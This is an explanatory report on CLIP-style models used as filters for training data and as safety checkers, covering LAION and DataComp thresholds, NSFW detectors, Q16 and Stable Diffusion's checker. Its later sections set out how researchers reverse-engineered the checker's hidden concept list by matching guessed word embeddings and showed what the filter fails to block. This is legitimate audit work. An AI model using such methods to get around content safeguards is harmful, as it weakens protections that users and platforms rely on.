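# CLIP-style image-text models as safety filters and dataset gatekeepers

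## How an image-text model scores a picture, and where the score decides

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that OpenAI released in 2021. It scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Developers soon began using scores from CLIP, and from "CLIP-style" models with the same design, to decide which web images to train a new model on, which generated pictures to withhold from a user, and which uploads to stop. Each of these uses depends on a threshold, the score at which the decision changes from keep to discard or from show to block.

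### Training on pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, using the text that came with each image instead of labels made for the purpose. An early version had to predict the caption word by word, and it learned slowly because many different texts can accompany the same image. The team switched to the easier task of matching a set of images with a set of texts.

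One neural network, the image encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Another, the text encoder, turns each text into a list of the same length (512 numbers in ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that several dataset builders have used). The encoders are trained on batches of N picture-text pairs. Combining every picture in a batch with every text gives N² combinations, of which N are real pairs and N² − N are wrong. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each produced more than a billion wrong combinations. After each batch, training adjusts both encoders slightly to raise the similarity between the embeddings of real pairs and lower it for wrong ones.

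The quantity that training drives down, the loss, has this form in the direction from picture to text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

Here x_i is the embedding of picture i and y_i that of its own text, both scaled to length one. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text out of all N texts in the batch, and the loss shrinks as that probability approaches 1. A second formula does the same for matching each text to the right picture, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two. CLIP learns the "temperature" τ during training. It starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, so by the end the model multiplies every similarity by 100 before comparing them.

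Some of CLIP's successors use a different loss. *DanQing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a new Chinese image-text dataset, explains that SigLIP classifies each image-text combination separately as a match or not. SigLIP, which several recent datasets rely on, still uses a pair of encoders and produces a similarity score.

### Why a good match scores 0.3

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

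$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

If a picture has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a text has the embedding (1, 0), multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Both embeddings have length 1, so dividing by their lengths leaves the score at 0.6. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

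Real scores fall within a small part of the possible range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which used CLIP to grade captions, found no negative scores, and most were between about 0 and 0.4. *Modest-Align* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored some 3.5 million image-text pairs from four common datasets. The mean was 0.30 in COCO, where people wrote the captions for the pictures, and about 87 percent of its pairs scored between 0.25 and 0.35. The mean was 0.29 in two collections of captions from the web. No pair in the four datasets reached 0.50. Dataset builders therefore set their cut-offs at around 0.2 to 0.3, and a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30 percent match.

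Matching pairs can score low because the training loss depends on how far the right caption outscores its rivals, not on how high it scores. Suppose the right caption scores 0.30 and a rival 0.25. The model multiplies both scores by 100 and exponentiates them, which turns the gap into odds of about 148 to 1. Raising the right caption's score to 0.9 would barely reduce the loss. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, tested this by adding a term to the loss that pulls true pairs together. The mean score of true pairs in COCO rose from 0.34 to 0.77, but retrieval by cosine did not improve. The altered model ranked the right match first 70.3 percent of the time, against 74.6 percent for the ordinary one.

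Pictures and texts also end up in separate regions of the space, an effect that Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They traced it to the random starting states of the two encoders and found that the loss then keeps the regions apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) hypothesizes that the loss alone is responsible, and *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) also attributes the gap to the loss rather than the starting state. Whatever the cause, a filter's threshold for comparing pictures with texts is useless for comparing pictures with pictures. Liang and colleagues found that pairs of photographs picked at random from COCO had an average cosine of 0.47, well above the typical score of a photograph with its own caption.

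A threshold chosen for one model does not carry over to another. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) report in *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit of a filtered dataset, that keeping the top 30 percent of the same pool requires a cut-off of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. Even with a single model, the style of the text affects the score. Liu and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.25 would discard 5 percent of COCO and 41 percent of Visual Genome, although people wrote the descriptions in both. Shen and colleagues set an upper limit on the score as well as a lower one, because the highest-scoring images were often little more than pictures of printed words.

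### Three ways to build a filter

The simplest filter needs no training. A developer writes down phrases, runs them through the text encoder once, and compares every new picture with the stored results. Radford and colleagues classified pictures this way, comparing each with the names of the possible categories and choosing the one with the best score. A safety filter can do the same with a concept list, a set of words or phrases for what the developer considers unsafe, and flag any picture that comes too close to one of them. Stable Diffusion's safety checker works this way. The method takes little computation and is easy to change, but it depends heavily on the wording. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) tested it on photographs that volunteers had rated as morally good or bad, comparing each with one sentence that called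 the image "something positive" and another that called it "something negative". The filter was good at clearing harmless photographs and noticeably worse at catching the bad ones.

To improve accuracy, the researchers used labelled photographs to tune the text embeddings of the two sentences. An optimisation procedure starts from the original embeddings and adjusts them, leaving the encoders unchanged, until they separate the photographs as well as possible. The resulting two lists of numbers no longer correspond to any sentence a person could read. Sixty labelled photographs were enough to raise accuracy above 90 percent. The resulting classifier, Q16, is named after the question about offensive content in a template for documenting datasets.

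A developer with labelled pictures can also drop the text encoder and train a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in the picture's embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). This is mathematically close to Q16, where a picture v is closer to phrase a than to phrase b exactly when v · (a − b), also a weighted sum, is positive. Schramowski and colleagues report probes that did much worse than their learned phrases, at 78 to 82 percent accuracy. But those probes used an older network without CLIP's training, so the comparison is better evidence about the embeddings than about the two methods.

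Variants of the probe are common. LAION, the organisation behind several large public image datasets, trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings to detect "not safe for work" (NSFW) pictures. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit of those datasets, gives the classifier's recommended threshold as 0.5. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of image generators, uses a similar image classifier and a matching one for the user's prompt, which it processes with CLIP's text encoder. The scores from these classifiers measure something different from cosines, even when the cut-offs look alike. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes a training run that kept only images with a LAION NSFW score below 0.2, while *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) reports dropping pairs whose picture and caption had a cosine below 0.20.

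### Where the score decides

The score is applied to the most pictures when someone builds a training set. Web pages attach a short description, the alt text, to many of their images, and dataset builders use it as a ready-made caption. Much of it is worthless, such as file names, strings of search keywords or the word "blank". A caption-match filter computes the cosine between image and alt text and keeps the pair only if the score exceeds a threshold. *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes a public dataset of more than five billion image links with captions, reports that this step removed about 90 percent of 50 billion candidates. For the image generator Qwen-Image, developers still applied two CLIP-style filters to captions from websites but also had another model write new captions, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). In *MONET* (2026), Aubin, Quintana and colleagues count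 thresholds on CLIP scores among the early methods, and they re-caption every image they keep in their open dataset of 104 million pairs.

An unsafe-image filter searches the same material for sexual, violent or otherwise unwanted pictures. The builder either deletes the flagged pictures or, as with LAION-5B, keeps and tags them. The same kind of filter can serve as a safety checker for an image generator, inspecting each finished picture before the user sees it. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) still includes such a checker among the defences it compares. A platform can also screen its users' uploads, then block flagged pictures or pass them to a human moderator.

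A caption-match filter tests whether a caption fits its picture. In the other three places, the test is whether the picture is acceptable, and neither test can replace the other. A caption-match filter will tend to keep a pornographic photograph with a frank and accurate caption, and will probably remove a harmless family snapshot labelled with its file name. *Yuan-TecSwin* describes its caption-match step as removing "inappropriate" pairs, but this means badly matched ones. Its developers used a separate detector to remove unsafe images. Qwen-Image's developers also kept the two steps apart, with an NSFW filter in the first stage of their pipeline and the match filters in the third. Unsafe-image filters check only the picture, and *Into the LAIONs Den* found that hateful captions remained after NSFW filtering.

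### Counting the mistakes

A filter that looks for unsafe pictures can fail in two ways. It can flag a harmless picture, a false positive, or let an unsafe one through, a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe pictures that it misses. Recall is the share of unsafe pictures that it catches, so recall and the false negative rate add up to 1. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are unsafe. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

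$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Lowering the threshold of an unsafe-image score catches more unsafe pictures but also flags more harmless ones. Where to set it depends on which mistake is worse. Aubin and colleagues had more images than they needed, so they removed a picture if any one of three detectors flagged it and accepted the extra false positives. False positives matter more on a platform, where each one is a harmless picture that belongs to a user.

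Precision and F1 also depend on how common unsafe pictures are in the pool. For example, a filter with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent could be applied to two pools of 10,000 pictures each. In one pool, 3 percent of the pictures are unsafe, about the share that LAION's own detector flagged in LAION-5B, and in the other, half are unsafe.

| | 3 percent unsafe | 50 percent unsafe |
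|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures caught | 270 of 300 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Harmless pictures flagged | 485 of 9,700 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Precision | 36% | 95% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Both columns describe the same filter, and test collections tend to resemble the right-hand one. Of the clearly rated photographs that Schramowski and colleagues used to test Q16, 57 percent were on the bad side. They report an F1 score of 0.97 for their best version on that mixture. The same filter would have lower precision on ordinary web images.

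No single kind of study settles how well these filters work. Developers' documents and code show which model, phrases and threshold a filter uses, but not how often it errs. Tests on labelled images measure error rates, but only for those images and as judged by the people who labelled them. Counts of what a dataset filter keeps can cover millions of pairs and reveal uneven treatment of groups, regions or websites, but without labels they cannot separate mistakes from correct removals. Searching a filtered dataset for harmful material can prove that some got through, but the number found is a minimum because the search may have missed more. Only training models on differently filtered data and comparing them can show how a filter affects the resulting model, and the cost usually keeps such experiments well below the scale of commercial systems.

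## What developers' documents show: filters for training data and for user uploads

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. Researchers who wanted to train similar models have most commonly used LAION's datasets instead. LAION and the team behind DataComp, a later benchmark, have both described their filtering in enough detail to trace an image from the web page to the training set.

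### From web page to training set

Both projects began with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose recent snapshots each cover about 3 billion pages. According to *LAION-5B*, LAION read only the archive's metadata files, which list the image tags on each page, and kept the images that had alt text, which is usually used by screen readers and search engines. Software sorted the alt text into English, other languages, and text with no clear language, which was often the name of a product or place. About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.

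LAION discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with duplicates and suspiciously large files. It then ran the caption-match filter. It also used CLIP embeddings to try to remove illegal material, but kept other explicit pairs and tagged them. The published dataset lists each picture's web address instead of including the picture itself, along with information such as its caption, the cosine similarity between the two and a score from an NSFW detector. Anyone who trains on the dataset can therefore apply stricter cut-offs without running CLIP again.

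DataComp put the safety filters first. It is a contest in which participants choose training data from a common pool, and fixed code then trains a CLIP-style model on whatever they chose. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, report how many pairs were left at each stage of building that pool, CommonPool:

| Stage | Pairs (billions) |
|---|---|
| Image addresses with alt text, without duplicates | 88 |
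| Downloads attempted | 40 |
| Downloads that succeeded | 16.8 |
| Left after the filters for unsafe text and images | 13.6 |
| Left after removing near-copies of test images | 13.1 |
| Random sample released as CommonPool | 12.8 |

Failed downloads removed about 23 billion pairs from the pool, and the safety filters removed about 3 billion. The team also used software to find and blur faces. It left caption-match filtering to the participants but supplied the cosine similarities from two versions of CLIP to make it easy.

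In both projects, OpenAI's CLIP selects the image-text pairs, and other developers then train a new CLIP on them. Hong and colleagues show this loop in a diagram. LAION acknowledged that its dataset would inherit the flaws and biases of the model that filtered it.

### How the builders chose a threshold

The first large dataset in the series, LAION-400M, kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. Schuhmann (2021) explains in the announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, that the team tried several cut-offs and looked at how well the texts fitted the images. Cut-offs of 0.28 and 0.29 also seemed acceptable in many cases, but the team preferred to be conservative. The accompanying paper, *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), also attributes the choice to human inspection. Neither account gives the number of pairs inspected or how often the inspectors agreed.

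For the English part of LAION-5B, known as LAION-2B-en, the team lowered the threshold to 0.28, a value it had earlier decided against. Because it was still using ViT-B/32, the lower threshold made the filter looser. For all other captions, it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. According to the announcement of *LAION-5B*, the team again chose both thresholds by human inspection. OpenAI released larger versions of CLIP while the team was building the dataset. The team suspected that filtering with ViT-B/32 had kept some pairs whose picture and text had little connection and removed some good ones.

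Knowing Machines' *models all the way*, an online investigation of LAION-5B, found that scores very often lie near the chosen threshold, so moving it by 0.02 affects a great many pairs. Only 22,645 pairs, about four in every million, score above 0.5. Pairs that score above 0.46 are mostly pictures of words that repeat the alt text, the same kind of image that led DanQing's builders to set an upper limit on scores.

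Gadre and colleagues chose their threshold by training models on different fractions of CommonPool, ranked by cosine similarity, and scoring each model on 38 tests of image classification and retrieval. The best training set kept roughly the top 30 percent, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. The tests cover such tasks as recognising objects, reading satellite images and finding the right photograph for a caption. None of them measures whether a dataset leaves out harmful pictures, so the threshold was chosen for model accuracy rather than safety.

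The two methods of choosing a cutoff gave almost the same value, 0.281 against LAION's 0.28. LAION's full recipe for its English dataset keeps only 1.3 billion pairs from CommonPool, compared with 3.8 billion for the cutoff alone, because it also requires an English caption. For their final dataset, DataComp-1B, Gadre and colleagues combined the top 30 percent by ViT-L/14 score with a second filter that also relies on CLIP. This filter sorts pictures into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP embeddings and keeps only the clusters closest to images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The combination left 1.4 billion pairs.

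### Why explicit pictures pass the match filter

A caption-match filter checks whether a picture matches its caption, not whether the picture is acceptable, so an explicit picture with an accurate caption can pass. LAION's first NSFW filter used CLIP to find explicit pictures by their closeness to words such as "porn". The better CLIP is at matching explicit pictures to those words, the more reliably a caption-match filter will pass the same pictures when their captions contain them.

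According to LAION's announcement, its NSFW detector flagged 2.9 percent of the English pairs that had already passed the 0.28 cut-off, or about 67 million, and 3.3 percent of the pairs in other languages. Some of those flags are mistakes, but the match filter clearly did not remove explicit material as a side effect.

### LAION's first filter for unsafe images

The LAION-400M team built its NSFW filter from words alone. Schuhmann describes a list of image categories, some harmless ("selfie", "illustration", "landscape") and some explicit ("porn", "sex"). A program compared each picture with every category and found the two closest. It tagged the picture "NSFW" if both were explicit, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was.

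This rule needs no threshold, because only the ranking matters. The drawback is that the tag depends on which other words are on the list. Adding a harmless category that resembles some explicit pictures could push an explicit category out of the top two and change the tags on those pictures.

The tags also controlled part of the search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). As Schuhmann describes the procedure, the program checked captions for words related to children or teenagers only if the picture was tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE", and dropped the picture if it found any. This check would have missed an explicit picture wrongly tagged "UNLIKELY". The program then repeated the comparison with a list of categories related to minors, dropping a picture if one of them came first or second. After that, it repeated the comparison with a list related to animals. When press reports in December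 2023 described suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, LAION (2023) pointed to these published steps as its safeguards and took its datasets offline.

Inspection of the discarded pictures showed that the steps removed many harmless ones. The team accepted this because it had a vast supply of further candidates. It also checked 3,456 pairs from the dataset by hand:

| | Filter flagged it | Filter did not flag it |
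|---|---|---|
| Explicit picture | 4 | 8 |
| Harmless picture | 73 | 3,371 |

The filter classified 97.7 percent of these pictures correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would have been correct for about 99.7 percent. Only 4 of the 77 pictures it flagged were explicit, a precision of 5 percent, and it caught 4 of the 12 explicit pictures. With so few explicit pictures, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. Schuhmann concluded that the tagging could be improved but that explicit material was too rare, at less than 1 percent, for this to matter. At the same rates, however, a dataset of 413 million pairs would contain about 1.4 million explicit pictures, nearly a million of them unflagged.

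### The trained NSFW detector

For LAION-5B, the team replaced the word list with a trained classifier. The training set had about 682,000 images in five classes: 369,507 "neutral", 207,969 "porn", 39,026 "drawing", 37,914 "sexy" and 28,134 "hentai" (explicit drawings in a Japanese style). The team searched LAION-400M for pictures whose CLIP embeddings lay close to keywords for each class, and added more drawings from two art collections. CLIP therefore played a large part in labelling the images as well as embedding them. Kinds of explicit picture that CLIP does not associate with the keywords would rarely have entered the training set labelled as explicit.

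The detector counts two of those classes, "neutral" and "drawing", as safe and the others as unsafe. All the unsafe classes are sexual, so the detector was not trained to treat a picture of a killing or a racist symbol as unsafe.

The error rates in *LAION-5B* are for the team's first detector, an ordinary image network that caught 96.45 percent of the unsafe pictures in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96 percent of the safe ones. The team then switched to a small network that takes CLIP's embedding of the picture as its input. This network works on the same principle as a linear probe, but its several layers make it slightly more flexible. For this second detector, the announcement gives only an accuracy of 96.1 percent on 3,000 hand-labelled images, half of them safe and half unsafe. If it made mistakes at the same rate on both kinds, more than half of its flags would be wrong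 in a dataset where 3 percent of pictures are unsafe.

LAION calls the detector's score "punsafe". It counted pictures above 0.5 as unsafe and told users that they could choose another value. Builders have since used very different ones:

| Dataset or training run | Cut-off | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B (2022) | above 0.5 | tagged, kept in the dataset |
| CommonPool (2023), retrained version | above 0.1 | removed |
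| LAION's revised dataset (2024), standard version | above 0.95, with suspicious words in the caption | removed |
| LAION's revised dataset (2024), "safe" version | above 0.45 | removed |
| Training run in *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) | 0.2 or above | removed |

For the "safe" version, LAION (2024) chose a threshold of 0.45 because, on visual inspection, it seemed to remove most explicit pictures. LAION based the 0.95 threshold on the scores of CSAM that other organisations had identified in the original dataset.

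*LAION-5B* contains two conflicting judgements of the detector. An appendix reports that the tags seemed to hide almost all unsafe results when added to a public search tool. It cites this as a reason for "confidence" that an image generator trained on the data would not be unexpectedly unsafe. The main text, however, warns users not to rely on the tags to create a "production-ready" subset. The warning is the better guide, because browsing search results gives only weak evidence about a dataset of nearly six billion pairs.

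### DataComp's stricter filters

Gadre and colleagues deleted the pairs that their safety filters flagged. To check captions, they used Detoxify, a language model that scores text in seven categories, including obscenity, threats and sexual explicitness. They removed a pair if its caption scored above 0.1 in any category. They chose this threshold after spot checks on a random sample of a million captions. They found that the model had trouble with innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English. Some explicit captions still got through, but a lower threshold would have removed too many harmless ones.

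For pictures, DataComp's team retrained LAION's detector on LAION's own training images, using a slightly different network. The new version was therefore trained on the same five classes and also misses violence. To choose a cut-off, the team ran it and Google's commercial detector of explicit content on 40,000 random images. At a cut-off of 0.1, DataComp's detector caught most of what Google's did, but it flagged 14.4 percent of the images, compared with 3.5 percent for Google's. At least three quarters of the images it flagged had therefore passed Google's check. Google's detector makes mistakes too, but a gap of this size suggests that CommonPool lost many harmless pictures.

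DataComp's text and image filters together removed about 19 percent of the downloaded pairs, while LAION's detector flagged about 3 percent of LAION-5B. These figures don't show how much the raw material differed in explicitness, because DataComp used a much lower cut-off, counted captions as well as images, and measured before any caption-match filter had run.

### Q16 as an aid to documentation

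LAION also ran Q16 on its dataset to cover more than sexual content. Schramowski and colleagues built this classifier from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a collection of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people helped rate from morally bad to morally good. The pictures illustrate more than 50 concepts, including harm, discrimination and exploitation. The researchers used the 962 pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as examples of inappropriate content and the 712 averaging above 3.5 as counterexamples. From these they learned two text embeddings, or prompts, and Q16 compares each new picture with them.

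The researchers left out the remaining 1,267 pictures, which had ratings in between. They therefore trained and tested Q16 only on clear cases, while an ordinary web dataset contains many pictures that people would rate as neutral or disagree about. Moral badness is also only a proxy for what a dataset builder may want to exclude. For example, a news photograph of a crime can show something everybody condemns and still be an acceptable picture.

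Schramowski and colleagues intended Q16 to help people document datasets, which is hard to do by hand. They cite RedCaps, a dataset of 12 million images, whose creators looked through 50,000 of them and found one with nudity. Q16 first picks out every image that might be inappropriate. A second model then describes those images, and the software makes a word cloud from the most frequent words. People are supposed to review the results at both steps. The first step errs on the side of flagging too much, and in ImageNet it picked out about 40,000 of 1.2 million images.

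A small team could look through 40,000 flagged pictures, but at the same rate Q16 would flag nearly 200 million in LAION-5B. LAION published a word cloud for the English part of the dataset, in which pornography, weapons, violence and racism are prominent. It noted that Q16 may also flag Halloween costumes, art, films, games and comics, and let users decide what to remove.

The researchers also wrote that offensiveness depends on social norms, and that people differ on those norms. Q16's "inappropriate" label may mainly reflect the standards of the people who collected and rated the training pictures, together with what CLIP had already learned from the web. A developer who uses Q16 as an automatic filter adopts those standards without the human review that was meant to correct them.

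### Warnings and continued use

OpenAI's model card for CLIP, the document that sets out the model's intended uses, put any deployed use out of scope. The datasheet for *LAION-5B* similarly rules out using the dataset as it stands to put models into production, calling this "neither safe nor responsible". The same paper reports that developers had nevertheless trained Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, on subsets of LAION-5B.

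LAION's detector is still available as a ready-made component. *NSFW Classifier*, a page in the 26.02 manual for NVIDIA's data-curation software, explains how to run the detector on a collection of images. NVIDIA's code reference shows that the software downloads the model from LAION's repository. Users set the cut-off themselves, and the manual advises them to calibrate it for their purpose by looking at a sample of scores. This is sensible because the cut-offs in the table above vary widely.

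NVIDIA's manual presents the detector as a way to find "explicit or unsafe content", while its *image.classifiers.nsfw* page describes it as a test for sexually explicit material. The narrower description fits the training data. Someone who relied on the broader one might expect the filter to catch gore or hate symbols.

A manual page can prove that a filter is available but not that anyone uses it. The 2025 and 2026 training runs in the previous section are better evidence of recent use of both LAION's NSFW scores and caption-match filters. In June 2026, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still presented LAION's datasets as the usual starting point for training a CLIP-style model outside OpenAI.

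### Filters for user uploads

Platforms, by contrast, have to judge each picture as it arrives. One common method is to compute a hash, a short code derived from the file, and compare it with a list of hashes from known abuse images. LAION used such lists, supplied by child-protection organisations, to clean its dataset in 2024. The ordinary hashes it used match only exact copies of a file, and no list can include a picture nobody has reported yet.

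A CLIP-style model can help detect new abuse images, since the embedding of an unreported image may lie close to those of known ones or to that of a phrase describing them. Discord, a chat platform, has described using such a model for this purpose. A description like this can show that a platform runs a filter and what the filter is for, but an outsider would need to know how many harmful uploads it misses and how many harmless ones it flags to judge whether it works.

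Judging by LAION's hand check, if a platform ran the word-list filter on a million uploads with the same mix of pictures as LAION-400M, the filter would flag about 22,000 pictures, about 1,200 of them correctly, and miss another 2,300 explicit ones. LAION could discard the 21,000 harmless pictures because it had billions more to choose from. A platform would have to either block them and justify that to the users who posted them, or pay people to review every flagged picture.

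## What the code shows: Stable Diffusion's safety checker and its list of concepts

An image generator's filter, like an upload filter, has to judge pictures that nobody has seen before. Stable Diffusion's safety checker does this with CLIP and a list of concepts. The developers published the code in August 2022 but released the concepts only as embeddings, without the corresponding words. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the checker in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recovered the list.

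### From finished picture to black rectangle

The checker uses ViT-L/14, the larger of the two CLIP versions that DataComp used, to convert the finished picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and the embeddings of 17 words or phrases, each with its own threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the checker replaces the picture with a black rectangle.

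| Threshold | Unsafe concepts |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | sexual |
| 0.19 | nude, naked, nsfw, porn, dick, vagina, explicit content, uncensored, fuck |
| 0.20 | areola |
| 0.21 | sex, 18+, nipples, visible nipples, naked breast |
| 0.22 | naked child |

The code calls the score a "cosine distance", and some papers have copied the term, but a higher value means a closer match.

These thresholds are low. DataComp's cut-off for matching captions to images was 0.243 with the same version of CLIP, so the checker can block a picture as "nude" at a score that DataComp would consider too low for a good caption. The thresholds are probably low partly because a single word scores lower than a full caption even when it fits, but fairly weak resemblances are still enough to trigger the checker.

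Unlike the LAION-400M team's word-list filter, Stable Diffusion's checker has no harmless categories to compare a picture with. If a picture of a dolphin scored 0.28 for "dolphin" and 0.20 for "nude", the checker would block it, because it never computes the "dolphin" score. An advantage of checking each concept independently is that adding one cannot change the result for another. But each added concept can cause the checker to block more pictures, including harmless ones, and never fewer.

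Before it tests the 17 unsafe concepts, the checker compares the picture with three "special care" concepts, all describing children: "little girl" (threshold 0.19), "young girl" (0.20) and "young child" (0.22). A match with any of these in effect lowers the threshold for every unsafe concept by 0.01, but does not block the picture by itself.

Rando and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of this step. In their main text, a special-care match lowers the other thresholds. In the pseudocode in their appendix, a match leaves the thresholds alone and the absence of a match lowers them. The code agrees with the main text. It comes from Diffusers, a software library for running image generators that the company Hugging Face maintains. The adjustment starts at 0 and changes to 0.01 after a special-care match. For each unsafe concept, the checker then computes

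$$\text{result} = \text{similarity} - \text{threshold} + \text{adjustment}$$

The checker rounds each result to three decimal places and blocks the picture if any result is above zero. Suppose a picture scores 0.185 for "nude", which has a threshold of 0.19. The result is −0.005, so the picture passes. If it also scores 0.23 for "young child", the "nude" result rises to 0.005 and the checker blocks the picture. The pseudocode would block the picture in the first case and pass it in the second.

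Matching two or three of the special-care concepts has the same effect as matching one, because the code sets the adjustment to 0.01 each time instead of adding to it. According to a comment in the code, developers can make the filter stricter by raising the adjustment's starting value, though this also blocks more harmless pictures. But if a developer raised it to 0.03, a special-care match would reset it to 0.01, making the checker more lenient with pictures that resemble children than with all others. To avoid this, the developer would have to raise the 0.01 value as well.

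### Nothing but sexual content

All 17 unsafe concepts concern sex or nudity, so the filter does not cover violence or gore. Rando and colleagues found that it did not block pictures of killings, even when the victim was a child. The special-care concepts do not change this, because they only tighten the thresholds for sexual concepts. The researchers also obtained some sexual pictures that the checker failed to block.

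Stable Diffusion's model card, quoted in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022), lists many misuses besides sexual content. They include depictions of "egregious violence and gore", demeaning portrayals of people and impersonation without consent, none of which the safety checker tests for.

Even so, *Text-to-image*, in Hugging Face's Diffusers documentation, describes the checker as estimating whether pictures "could be considered offensive or harmful". This description is too broad, as was NVIDIA's description of LAION's detector.

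### The argument over the hidden list

Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the teams behind Stable Diffusion and its Hugging Face version. The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. According to the generator's model card, however, the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, an explanation added in natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*.

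Hiding the words did little to prevent that. A phrase always produces the same embedding, so anyone who guesses the phrase can confirm the guess. Rando and colleagues ran CLIP's text encoder on lists of common English words, profanities, body parts and the names of large Reddit forums, and looked for exact matches among the hidden embeddings. The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that costs less than a dollar to rent. They recovered 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts exactly and came close on the other two, guessing "naked person" when the concept was "naked child".

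They could check their guesses because LAION had already published the list in plain text, in a file that Stable Diffusion's documentation did not mention. The file contains five special-care concepts, but the checker uses only three, and the reason remains unclear.

Rando and colleagues agreed that sparing users explicit words was a valid reason to hide the list, but they thought the drawbacks outweighed it. They were mainly concerned about developers who build Stable Diffusion into their own products. Without the list, these developers could not properly judge the risk or decide whether they needed a second filter, such as one for violence. The researchers also warned that developers could use hidden concepts for censorship, since nobody can tell from 768 numbers whether they represent pornography or a political symbol. They similarly criticized OpenAI for describing the filter of its image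 generator DALL·E in a blog post without listing the exact concepts it blocked.

The developers could have met most of these objections without printing any explicit words. When they added the explanation to the model card, one reader of natolambert's proposal asked for "at least broad hints" about what the checker detected besides nudity. It would have been enough to answer that the checker covers only sexual content. That would have told product developers what was missing and would hardly have helped anyone reverse-engineer the filter.

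The lack of documentation still caused confusion after the list was public. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested the checker two years later and wrote that its developers had not revealed the 17 concepts. When the checker flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, they could only guess that some of the concepts might represent similarly shaped objects. The published list includes words for genitals, which is consistent with that guess.

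### What it means to define a category by phrases

It is not clear who chose the 17 phrases. LAION's file suggests that the list came from LAION, but it contains no explanation of how the checker uses the concepts. The checker in the Stable Diffusion code came from Patrick von Platen, a Diffusers developer, according to the record of the code change, Esser's *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*. Rando and colleagues report that it was added only three days before the public release.

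CompVis, a research group in Munich, shared the checker, but the *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has only "More information needed" under developer, test data, metrics and results.

The thresholds are just as hard to trace. natolambert describes them as "hand-engineered", and none of these documents identifies the pictures used to set them or explains why "areola" has a threshold of 0.20 and "nipples" one of 0.21. With Q16, a reader can at least find out how people rated the pictures used to build it. Boykis, who had worked in content moderation, was struck by how much the checker depended on human judgement, and noted that moderators' lists of forbidden content can be "miles long".

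All the phrases are in English. The checker checks only the finished picture, so the language of the user's prompt does not directly affect the result. The result depends on which pictures CLIP learned to associate with these English words. People in different countries disagree about which pictures count as "sexual" or "explicit", but the checker uses the same associations everywhere.

Some of the phrases, unlike "naked breast", do not describe anything visible. People attach labels such as "nsfw", "18+" and "uncensored" to content for many reasons. A website might use "uncensored" for pornography, a political interview or war footage. CLIP's embedding of the word depends on the pictures that accompanied it in training, and a developer cannot tell from the word what those were.

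A short phrase also leaves no room for exceptions. A moderation policy can forbid nudity but allow paintings, medical illustrations and breastfeeding. The checker has only "nude" and its near-synonyms, and a picture of a marble statue may well score as similar to them. A developer could add a phrase for statues, but the checker has no rule that would let a match make a picture more likely to pass.

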